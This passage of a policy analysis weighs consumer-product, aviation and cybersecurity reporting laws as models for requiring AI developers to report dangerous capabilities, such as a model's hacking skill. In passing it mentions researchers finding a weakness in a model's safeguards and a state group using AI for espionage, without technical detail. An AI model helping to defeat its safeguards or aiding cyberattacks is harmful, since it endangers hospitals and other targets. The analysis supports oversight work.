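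The company can't extend this time by keeping its executives ignorant. The CPSC considers a company informed once the information reaches any employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. It also assumes that the company knows whatever it would have learned by looking into complaints with due care. Ten days into the company's investigation, the agency presumes that the company has found everything a diligent inquiry would have found.

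A similar rule for AI would have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI says it learned of from Hugging Face. Imputing knowledge to OpenAI could have started a reporting deadline earlier, when a careful developer would have noticed the warning signs that California says OpenAI missed. But the rule mainly concerns following up on information a company already has. A developer that never tested its model for hacking might have nothing to follow up on, so the rule does not settle whether a reporting duty would discourage testing.

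### Penalties for silence

The maximum civil penalty is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). The U.S. Code required the agency to publish its next inflation adjustment by 1 December 2026. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would raise the limit for each violation to $250,000 and abolish the limit for a series.

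Companies have paid penalties close to the limit even after trying to fix the problem. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) concerns treadmills that sped up, slowed down or stopped on their own. The company received at least 874 reports of this over four and a half years, including at least 71 involving injuries. In 2021 it twice changed how it made the treadmills, but it did not report the hazard as the law required.

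Clorox likewise took steps against bacterial contamination in some of its Pine-Sol cleaners but did not report it until September 2022, according to the CPSC (2026). It agreed to pay a $14.15 million penalty. By the same logic, an AI developer that found a dangerous capability and quietly strengthened its safeguards would still have to report it to the government.

A knowing and wilful failure to report is also a crime, with a maximum of five years in prison.

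### The Gree dehumidifiers

Prosecutors first used that criminal penalty against executives in a case about dehumidifiers that caught fire. Charley Loh and Simon Chu were part owners of Gree USA, which sold appliances made by its Chinese parent company. Loh was chief executive and Chu was chief administrative officer, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025).

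In September 2012 the two men received multiple reports that the dehumidifiers were defective and could catch fire. Prosecutors said the men kept selling them for at least six months before telling the CPSC, according to CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers*. The judge who sentenced them found that complaints and tests had made them certain of the danger, Courthouse News reported. Recall notices for a larger group of Gree dehumidifiers listed more than 450 fires, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

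The companies settled first. Gree USA pleaded guilty to failing to report, and its parent entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors later drop a charge if the company keeps to the terms. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) puts the criminal resolution at $91 million, more than five times the civil maximum.

In November 2023 a jury convicted Loh and Chu of failing to give the CPSC required information and of conspiring to defraud the agency, but acquitted them of wire fraud, according to Audacy's *2 Southern California executives convicted in dehumidifiers scheme case*. In June 2025 the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Prosecutors had asked for up to ten years each, and the defence for probation. Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reports that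 both men appealed their convictions and sentences. The case is therefore better evidence of how prosecutors use the duty than of how appeal courts will interpret it.

Section 15(b) does not make it a crime to sell a faulty product. If Loh and Chu had reported the fires in September 2012, they could not have been guilty of failing to report, even though the dehumidifiers would have been just as dangerous. Their acquittals on wire fraud suggest that the jury could convict them for their silence without finding that they had defrauded their customers. If AI developers had a similar duty, a chief executive could go to prison for not reporting a dangerous capability, and a company that missed the deadline would at least have an offence to disclose in return for a decision not to prosecute.

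The case is weaker evidence that the duty gets companies to report hazards before anyone is hurt. Gree's customers reported fires and Johnson's reported falls, which gave investigators a trail of complaints to follow. A result from a sealed test leaves no such trail outside the company. Enforcement was also slow, with the sentences coming almost 13 years after the first reports of fires. It may become slower. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* says former CPSC staff fear the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts.

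### What a company gets for reporting

The CPSC generally may not publish what a company reports under section 15(b). It can do so if it files a complaint alleging a substantial product hazard, settles with the company over the product, publishes a health or safety finding, or has the manufacturer's consent.

A report is not an admission, and the company can deny in the report that its product has a reportable defect. The regulations' broad definition of "defect" applies only to this Act, so the company can argue that reporting a defect to the CPSC does not concede one in a product-liability case.

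These protections do not prevent an injured customer from suing, or from demanding the company's own copy of the report during the suit. Section 15(b) limits the use of a report in a prosecution, but only if the report says that a product broke certain rules and the prosecution is under a separate law on hazardous substances. A company that reports a defect in a product that broke no rule gets no equivalent protection.

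Consumer product law protects employees better than California's AI law does. A company may not retaliate against a worker for telling it, the federal government or a state attorney general about something the worker reasonably believes violates a law the CPSC enforces. Failing to report a hazard is itself a violation, so an engineer who reports that failure is protected. Under California's AI law, an engineer in a similar position may have to show a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

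Reporting also does not automatically lead to a recall. Many reports require no corrective action because CPSC staff conclude that the defect does not create a substantial hazard. For recalls, the agency offers a quicker procedure called Fast Track. A company that uses it must stop selling the product immediately and be ready within 20 working days to offer customers a refund, repair or replacement. In return, according to CPSC's *Fast Track Recall Program*, staff do not make a preliminary determination that the product contains a defect creating a substantial hazard.

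This spares the company a damaging official finding, but the company can still be penalised for reporting late. The company and the agency also issue a joint news release, which ends the secrecy. An audit by the CPSC Office of Inspector General (2017) found the programme effective at removing unsafe products quickly, and participating companies agreed. But many of them had already stopped selling the product when they filed, so Fast Track may account for less of the speed than the audit suggests.

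### Is a dangerous capability a defect?

The Act probably does not cover frontier models. It applies to articles for consumers to use at home, at school or in recreation, and a court might not regard a model that customers use over the internet as an article. Congress could easily change that definition, but it would be harder to adapt the word "defect" to models.

Calling something a defect requires some idea of what the product would be like without it. A fire hazard in a dehumidifier is clearly a defect because nobody wants it. But the regulations also include the example of a kitchen knife. Its blade can seriously injure someone, but its sharpness is not a defect because the knife would be useless without it. Mythos Preview's hacking ability looks a lot like the knife's sharpness, because the skill that could let a criminal into a hospital network is the same one that Project Glasswing's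 partners used to secure their software.

But usefulness doesn't always excuse a danger. The regulations also give the example of a kite made of material that conducts electricity. The material makes the kite beautiful, but it can electrocute someone if the kite catches on a power line, and the regulations call this a design defect. The CPSC weighs how useful the product is and whether it needs the dangerous feature against factors such as how severe and obvious the risk is, who is exposed to it, whether warnings would help, and whether the company could foresee misuse.

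These factors conflict for Mythos Preview. The skill is very useful, and because it came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, removing it might make the model worse at ordinary work. But the people most at risk would include hospital patients who had never used the model and could not see the danger coming. A warning label would not deter a criminal, and the misuse was easy to foresee. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this was a defect. The CPSC would advise a treadmill maker with the same doubt to report, but a developer worried about another export order might decide not to.

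The concept works much better for safeguards. Another example in the regulations is a garage fan that fails to switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, which is defective because people rely on it. Under an AI version of section 15(b), the weakness that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5's safeguards would be a fairly ordinary defect, although Anthropic could argue that it was too narrow to create a substantial hazard. Distributors have to report too, so a cloud company that resold the model would have its own duty unless it knew the agency had already been adequately informed.

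A legislature could avoid the word "defect" by using only the trigger for an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, which does not require a fault. The company must still weigh the product's usefulness, how many people are exposed and whether a safer design is feasible. A developer that kept its model on isolated machines could truthfully say that almost nobody was exposed. As with California's summaries of risk from internal use, good containment would make the finding less likely to reach the government.

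An agency could also list dangerous features in advance. The CPSC can declare by rule that having or lacking a particular feature makes a type of product a substantial hazard. An AI agency might list the ability to write a working attack on a fully patched browser without human help. But the CPSC can do this only for features that are readily observable and that an effective voluntary standard already addresses. Hacking ability often becomes apparent only after weeks of expert testing, and the AI industry has no settled standard for how much is acceptable.

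### Section 15(b) and the common test

Even if a model counted as a consumer product and its hacking ability as a defect, section 15(b) would not require a report in the common test. The section applies only to products already distributed in commerce, and an unreleased model has not been distributed. Giving outside partners early access might count as distribution, but Project Glasswing's partners were organisations securing software rather than consumers.

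This limit makes sense for treadmills, since the CPSC's main remedy is to get them back from customers. It makes less sense for an AI model, because a recall cannot retrieve copies of the weights once the developer has published them. The government therefore needs to hear about hazards before release.

Congress could take the trigger from H.R. 9477, which depends on whether a model could materially help cyberattacks, not on whether it is defective. It could keep the rest of section 15(b) and apply it to any model a company has trained, released or not. If an engineer had recognised on 2 March what Mythos Preview could do, the government would have heard by about 24 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. H.R. 9477 has a shorter deadline of seven days, but the rule on imputed knowledge would be a useful addition to the bill, because it would prevent a company from arguing that its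 engineers' belief was not its own.

A version of Fast Track could reward a developer that immediately restricted access to the model and produced a containment plan within 20 working days. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold the model from the public resembled the first step. The joint news release, however, would have to wait until software makers had patched the flaws the model had found. The developer would also want a limit on how its report could be used, which Fast Track doesn't offer. It would benefit from avoiding an official finding of danger, but without that limit the report could still be evidence in a later lawsuit.

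## Aviation: immunity for prompt reports of mistakes

Consumer product law punishes companies that stay silent about a hazard. American aviation also rewards people for coming forward. A pilot or airline that promptly reports an honest mistake can often avoid a penalty for it.

The oldest of these programmes followed a crash. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability and quietly fixes its own model similarly leaves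 other developers without a warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to run the system because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage trust. NASA began taking reports in April 1976.

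### How NASA handles a report

Anyone involved in aviation can report a hazard as well as an event. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the reporter's name stays on the report, so prosecutors can identify a pilot who admits a crime.

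NASA strips all other reports of anything that could identify the reporter or other people involved. An analyst may first phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of that part, and it destroys the original report after processing.

When a report reveals a serious hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to an organisation that can deal with it. A 2023 alert concerned confusing markings on a taxiway at Los Angeles International Airport. The hazard was worth reporting even though the markings met the official standards, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA could not have ordered the change because it has no authority to correct safety problems itself.

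NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

Removing names works well to hide a pilot's identity because there are many thousands of pilots, but it would do little to hide a frontier developer's because there are only a handful. If NASA had circulated the Mythos Preview test results anonymously in March 2026, readers would have known whose they were by 7 April, when Anthropic published them. Officials would also want to keep asking the developer about its safeguards, which they could not do if they had destroyed the record of its name.

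### When the FAA waives a penalty

A federal regulation, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, prohibits the agency from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The only exception is information about accidents or crimes.

The FAA may still learn of the mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller, and open a case. The pilot then needs conditional immunity. The FAA may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets every condition in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular that explains the system:

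- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to hold the certificate.
- No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

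Suppose a pilot drifts below her assigned altitude on 2 March, realises it at once and mails a report on 10 March. A controller has already told the FAA. If she meets the other conditions, the FAA can record a violation, but she keeps flying. With that violation on record, she may not get a second waiver if she makes another mistake within five years. The waiver is a common reason for filing, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*.

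### Programmes for employees and companies

An AI developer is a company with many employees, so two other FAA programmes fit it better than a scheme used mainly by individual pilots.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), or ASAP, employees of a participating company report safety problems to a committee made up of a company manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what corrective action to recommend. If it can't agree about a report of an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides. The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, provided the employee completes any corrective action.

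The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations and of events outside the person's work. It also excludes reports that appear to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, and the FAA can use anything in those reports as evidence. The committee may exclude someone who repeats a mistake it has already dealt with. But it can't reject a report for being late if the FAA has no other source for the information. An AI agency could usefully copy that rule, since a late report of a danger nobody else knows about is much better than none.

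The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) covers companies that report their own apparent violations. The FAA forgoes any penalty if:

- The company reports immediately, and no later than 24 hours after detecting the apparent violation, before the FAA learns of it elsewhere.
- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- It does not call into question whether the company is qualified.
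- The company immediately stopped the conduct, to the FAA's satisfaction.
- The company has developed or is developing a full fix and a schedule for it, including a later self-audit to check that the fix worked.

The FAA ordinarily rejects a disclosure that a company makes during or in anticipation of an FAA investigation, or in connection with an accident or incident. It can use an entire rejected disclosure as evidence, unless it rejected the disclosure because no violation had occurred.

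The 24-hour limit is far stricter than the Justice Department's rough guide of six months. It suits a missed inspection, which a company discovers at a particular moment, but it would be harder to apply to Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability became clear gradually over six weeks.

The circular says it does not have the force of law, so a company might worry that the FAA could break its promise. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a federal appeal case in which an individual successfully claimed immunity under an earlier version of the circular. That is some reassurance, but a legislature could give more by putting the promise in a statute.

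### Evidence that the programmes improve safety

The programmes bring in information. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA’s Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* (2014) reports that 98% of the larger commercial carriers had taken part in the company disclosure programme since 2008. In one case an airline reported that it had flown an aircraft four times with an expired battery. It traced the error to a fault in its parts-tracking system, fixed it and had reported no similar incident since. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight.

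It is much harder to show that the programmes have prevented crashes, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Aircraft, training and navigation all improved over the same 50 years, and there is no American aviation system without ASRS to compare against.

The number of reports is not a reliable measure of safety either. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which helps smaller operators run ASAPs, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, and the violations it recorded fell from six to zero (*ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, 2025). The foundation suggests that safety may have improved, that winter weather may have raised the January figure, or that people may simply have reported less.

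The design has not always worked elsewhere. NASA runs a similar confidential system for railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroads took part. They doubt that AI developers would be as willing as airlines to take part, partly because competition discourages sharing. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. This supports the idea that protection encourages candour, but the physicians were only predicting their own behaviour, and a company's lawyers may be more cautious.

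### Official criticism

The worst known abuse of the company programme involved Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 the airline found that it had missed mandatory inspections on some of its aircraft. An FAA inspector encouraged it to make a formal self-disclosure, which would let it avoid penalties, and the FAA accepted the disclosure even though it had already accepted several similar ones. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that Southwest kept flying the aircraft for eight days after first notifying the FAA, making 1,451 flights. The airline later determined that 46 aircraft had been in violation, and inspections found cracks in five. The Inspector General's office blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA's inspection office and the airline.

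The programme already required companies to stop a violation immediately, so the main failure was that the FAA did not enforce this requirement. Six years after that finding, the 2014 audit showed that checking was still weak. Of 110 disclosures, 77 had no details of a follow-up inspection. Three of the ten airlines the auditors visited had not carried out the self-audits they had promised. One new inspector accepted three disclosures about flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine like them.

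ASAP has had similar problems. In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked the committee to accept the accident into the programme, and it did. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline, and he later passed the airline confidential information from a hotline complaint about the decision. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) reports that some committees saw ASAP as an "amnesty program". It argues that accepting accidents defeats the programme's purpose, because investigators will learn about them anyway. The 2020 circular still does not list accidents among its exclusions, though the FAA can investigate them using evidence from other sources.

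The inspector general also criticised the equivalent programme for air traffic controllers for making it harder for the FAA to discipline or remove unsafe workers who reported their own involvement in serious events, according to Safety+Health's *OIG*.

An AI agency could easily repeat these mistakes. If it waived a penalty because a developer promised better containment, it would need technical staff to check the containment. People with those skills may have worked for the developer or may hope to work there. Without checks, a developer could report the same failure every few months without fixing it.

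### Why immunity needs a penalty behind it

The FAA can offer immunity because aviation has many detailed rules. They cover altitudes, inspections, batteries and the number of flight attendants, so an honest mistake is often a violation. The developer in the common test has made no mistake and broken no comparable rule.

Suppose an AI agency copied the FAA's company programme word for word, and the developer reported its finding within 24 hours. Under the FAA's circular, the agency closes a disclosure "with no action" if the facts show no violation. The developer would gain nothing by reporting, because it faced no penalty. The public might also gain less than it would from an airline's disclosure. An airline has to fix the problem to keep its immunity, but the developer wouldn't need immunity, so it wouldn't have to promise a fix.

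An offer of immunity would add little to a developer's reasons for reporting a dangerous capability when it has broken no law. People in aviation do often report hazards when no rule has been broken. The taxiway markings in Los Angeles met the standards, and the charter foundation recorded only six violations in a month with 210 reports. But a pilot risks almost nothing by reporting, and she has to use the same runways herself. She may also be unsure whether she broke a rule, in which case the possible waiver gives her a further reason to report. A developer can be fairly sure that its test was lawful, and reporting the result might lead to an export order or help someone sue. It may still report out of conscience, as OpenAI arguably did with Astra.

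A reporting duty would create penalties that an agency could waive. If Congress required developers to report dangerous capabilities within seven days, the agency could forgive a company that missed the deadline because it honestly misread a test result, as long as it reported within 24 hours of realising its error. Congress could also write rules for testing, such as a requirement to isolate models from the internet, and waive penalties for accidental breaches that developers report promptly. This would probably lead developers to report near misses, but it would not prompt a report of the Mythos Preview finding, because a well-contained test would comply with all the rules.

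Aviation law relies on a duty to report for the problem most like the common test. An AI developer resembles an aircraft manufacturer more than a pilot, and manufacturers must report failures, malfunctions and defects, including some defects that could cause a dangerous event but have not yet. The FAA says its main company disclosure programme cannot cover anyone under such a duty. Manufacturers have their own immunity programme, but the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) is for disclosing apparent noncompliance with the rules. However, the duty to report potential defects has the same limitation as the duty for consumer products, since it applies only once the product has left the manufacturer's quality system.

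Protection from some civil damages could take the place of a waived fine. A developer that fears lawsuits might report promptly in return for it, even if it had broken no rule. But when the FAA waives a fine, only the Treasury loses money, whereas if Congress waived damages, an injured hospital patient might lose compensation because a company had filed a report. A limit on using the report as evidence would cost the patient much less, since she could still sue using other evidence. Anyone proposing aviation-style immunity for AI developers has to decide who should bear that loss.

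### A separate accident investigator

Aviation also separates collecting reports from investigating accidents. NASA collects reports but cannot punish anyone or compel anyone to talk. The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and documents but cannot impose fines, and Congress has barred litigants from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The FAA handles enforcement. Wei and Heim argue that companies are more willing to cooperate with the board because it is independent, has no regulatory power, and lets them take part in its investigations and see what it learns.

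No American body plays this role for AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it. California could issue subpoenas, but it was preparing a possible lawsuit. A board like the NTSB could have demanded the full record without seeking a penalty. But such a board would have had no accident to investigate in the common test, so it could not replace a system for collecting hazard reports.

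H.R. 9477 would send reports of dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department. Congress could apply the same separation here by instead choosing a recipient with no power over exports or releases. That body would still have to pass on urgent warnings, as NASA does, so the change would reduce developers' fear of restrictions but not eliminate it.

### The aviation programmes and the common test

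A reporting system modelled on ASRS would accept a report of the finding but would not require the developer to send one. Copying the company disclosure programme would not give the developer a reason to report either, because the programme offers immunity from penalties and the developer would not face any.

A programme modelled on ASAP would have a better chance of alerting the government, because an employee could make the report. Suppose an engineer had told such a committee on 2 March what Mythos Preview could do. Even with the seven-day delay that the auditors criticised in the El Paso case, the government's member would have known by 9 March, about four weeks before Anthropic's announcement. The company generally could not have used the report to discipline the engineer. Unions help run many ASAPs, and AI companies have almost no unions, but the FAA allows programmes without a union.

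FAA inspectors receive reports before committee meetings but may skip the meetings about reports that involve no violation. A report of a capability discovery would also involve no violation, so the government's committee member would need to read such reports carefully.

The company's risks would barely change, since a program like ASAP would not protect it from lawsuits or an export order. It could refuse to join or, if the program followed the FAA's rules, withdraw at any time. But it would decide whether to join before it knew what its next model could do, which might be easier than deciding to report a particular alarming result a few weeks before a release.

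## Cybersecurity: legal protection for sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can protect companies that share information about dangers to computer systems. It is the main American example of a safe harbour for reporting a danger when nobody has committed an offence, unlike the aviation regulator's penalty waivers, which apply only to people who have broken a rule. Lawyers often call the Act CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA, which Congress set up three years later.

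Before the Act, companies had legal reasons not to share threat information. CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists the risks of exposing secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust scrutiny and facing shareholder lawsuits. In May 2000, an information-sharing body for financial firms learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but did not alert the relevant agencies directly. The virus reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices.

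### What companies may share, and how

The Act covers defensive measures, which are ways of protecting a system, and "cyber threat indicators". U.S. Code (2020) defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or a method of defeating a security control. The definition also includes a catch-all for other attributes of a cybersecurity threat.

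A company may share either kind of information with other companies or with the government, as long as its purpose is to protect computer systems or the data on them. It must first remove any personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.

Companies can share threat information with one another in any form. But if a company sends information to the federal government electronically, the Act protects it from lawsuits only if it uses a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, which accepts emails, web forms and automated feeds. There are exceptions for follow-up discussions and for a regulated company's communications with its own federal regulator. The President can designate another agency to run a second channel, but not the Defense Department or the NSA.

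A developer that emailed its test results to the NSA might therefore lose part of the protection. Anthropic briefed both the Commerce Department and CISA about Mythos Preview. Emailing CISA would have been safer than emailing Commerce, because CISA is part of Homeland Security.

### The protections

A company that follows these rules gets five main protections:

- **Lawsuits:** Courts must dismiss any suit against a private company for sharing or receiving the information, under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024).
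- **Privilege:** Giving the information to the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.
- **Public records:** Journalists and competitors cannot obtain it through the Freedom of Information Act or similar state laws.
- **Antitrust:** Competitors can exchange it, and help one another deal with a threat, without breaking antitrust law.
- **Regulation:** Federal, state and local governments may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action over them. Agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity can still use it when they write rules for computer systems.

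The U.S. Code also limits how federal agencies can use an indicator. They can use it to find and fix vulnerabilities, respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecute certain crimes, including hacking and espionage.

The limit on regulation suits a capability discovery unusually well because a contained test is lawful. If a developer's finding counted as an indicator, the Commerce Department would have trouble using it to justify an export order. But Commerce could still rely on information from other sources. Before the June order against Anthropic, officials had the company's published test results and had received a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

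### What the Act does not protect

The Act does not protect a company from liability for the underlying danger. In the earlier example, a criminal uses a newly released model to shut down a hospital. If the developer had emailed CISA before the release about an attack the model had written against hospital software, the hospital could still sue over the release, though not over the email.

The software's maker might have wanted to sue over the email, perhaps because the developer had told the government about a flaw before anyone could patch it. The Act would stop that suit, but a developer deciding whether to report a dangerous model probably worries much more about the hospital.

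The hospital might also be able to use the email as evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) mentions that the Act protects information from disclosure in court proceedings. However, the disclosure clause mainly covers requests for government records, and the Act does not expressly bar the hospital from demanding the company's own copy or showing it to a jury, so a cautious lawyer would assume that the hospital could get the email.

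Sharing is also voluntary. The U.S. Code prevents federal agencies from using the Act to demand information or to make a contract conditional on sharing it. A company that receives a warning has no duty under the Act to do anything about it.

### The lapses of 2025 and 2026

Congress originally passed the Act with a ten-year term. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The second extension ran to the end of September, so the Act was in force while Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. A third extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, and the Act was still in force on 5 December.

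The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, has refused to allow a long extension unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

There is little sign that the law's expiry cut the flow of threat information by the 80% to 90% that one congressional staffer predicted before the first lapse. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A former CISA official told MeriTalk during the first lapse that it would cause no immediate disruption, though companies with new information would have to consult their lawyers before sharing it.

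This is weak evidence about how much the protections matter. The Act was in force for most of the year Daniel described, and he gave an impression rather than a count. Companies with existing sharing arrangements may also have continued because they expected Congress to renew the law. Daniel did suspect that the uncertainty had discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That matters more for AI developers, since many have little experience of sharing threat information with the government.

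### How much companies use the government channel

The Congressional Research Service found that government agencies supply most of the indicators in Automated Indicator Sharing, Homeland Security's automated feed. Companies contribute voluntarily. Companies mainly receive government information through the feed, although Congress wanted to learn what companies knew.

Homeland Security's inspector general found in September 2025 that CISA had met the Act's requirements by maintaining guidance, among other things, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Shutdown Turns Focus to Cyber Information-Sharing Law*. An agency can evidently comply with the Act even if companies share little information with it. GAO, the congressional watchdog, has also described long-standing barriers to sharing that agencies reported between 2016 and 2022. In response, CISA planned to make it easier to declassify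 threat information and worked on the quality and timeliness of its data.

Companies also share information outside the feed through industry bodies, some of which pass it on to the government. CNAS credits the Act with helping these bodies grow, so the safe harbour may have done more for sharing between companies than for reporting to officials. A similar safe harbour for AI could lead developers to warn one another about a dangerous model while the government hears late or not at all.

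### CIRCIA: a reporting duty with a use limit

In 2022 Congress decided that voluntary sharing was not enough to show the government which attacks were happening. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

The duty depends on a detailed rule, which CISA has not yet issued. The agency missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and later aimed for September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). At a House hearing on 2 December, Nicholas Leiserson of the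 Institute for Security and Technology said that until CIRCIA takes effect, incidents might be reported only "in some soda straw way" (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

CIRCIA protects reports better than the 2015 Act does because it limits how they can be used. Nobody can demand the report in a lawsuit or use it as evidence in any court or regulatory proceeding. The same applies to drafts and other documents that the company created only to prepare the report. Claimants can still get everything else, including the engineers' original logs. H.R. 9477, the House bill on dangerous AI capabilities, would protect reports in much the same way.

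CIRCIA also stops anyone from suing a company just for filing a report, but the company stays liable for any poor security that led to the incident.

Regulators may not use information they obtained solely through these reports to take action against a company, unless they let companies satisfy the regulators' own reporting rules by filing with CISA. That arrangement spares companies from filing twice, but it also reduces their protection.

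CIRCIA also deals with the problem of reports going to the wrong office. Any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA must immediately review the reports it receives under CIRCIA, and it sends anonymized warnings when one reveals a continuing threat. An AI reporting law could copy this, so that a developer could tell Commerce about a model that can hack and expect the people who protect hospitals to hear about it the next day.

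### Is a dangerous AI capability a cyber threat indicator?

The 2015 Act clearly covers Mythos Preview's individual discoveries. An unknown flaw in a browser is a security vulnerability, and a working attack on it is a method of exploitation. Anthropic could have shared both with CISA or with the browser's maker under the Act's protection.

The larger finding, that the model could produce thousands of such discoveries, is harder to fit into the definition. A developer could argue that the model is itself a method of exploiting vulnerabilities, especially if the developer's report explains how testers got the model to write attacks. The developer could also use the catch-all, arguing that a new tool anyone could use to break into computers is an attribute of the threat those computers face.

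The opposing argument is that an indicator must describe or identify something fairly specific. A count of the exploits a model wrote in a test measures its skill but does not identify a flaw to patch or an attack to block. It is also hard to call a model a cybersecurity threat when it is on an isolated machine and no outsider can use it.

The first argument fits the Act's purpose better, because a warning about the model would help companies prepare. But the second is strong enough that a careful lawyer could not promise protection for the whole report. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he still wanted Congress to update them. The CNAS commentary he co-wrote notes that Homeland Security's November 2025 guidance does not mention AI, and that companies don't know which AI issues the Act covers.

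The automated feed would be a poor place for the finding in any case, because it defines an indicator as a technical sign that an attack is imminent, is under way, or may already have succeeded. A developer would do better to send an email, which can include an explanation.

The Act works better when someone has already misused a model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's AI to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. Details of the group's methods would probably count as indicators, because they describe an actual attack.

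It is unclear whether the Act covers ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique that Amazon's researchers used on Claude Fable 5 might count as a method of defeating a security control. But a court could decide that the safeguards control what the model will do for a customer and don't protect a computer system. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and many people who try to trick a chatbot may be doing only that.

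Congress could settle these questions by adding AI capabilities to the definition. It would have to specify how dangerous a capability must be, which is difficult because there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how well generative AI can attack computers, according to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). The update CNAS proposes would help less because it concentrates on distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. A company can report distillation attempts without mentioning what its model can do.

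A finding about biological weapons would almost certainly fall outside the Act. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of what agencies may do with an indicator they have received, and the information must still concern a threat to computers. A developer could report under the Act that its model had found a flaw in the software a DNA supplier uses to screen orders, but the Act would not protect a report that the model could teach a novice to grow a dangerous virus.

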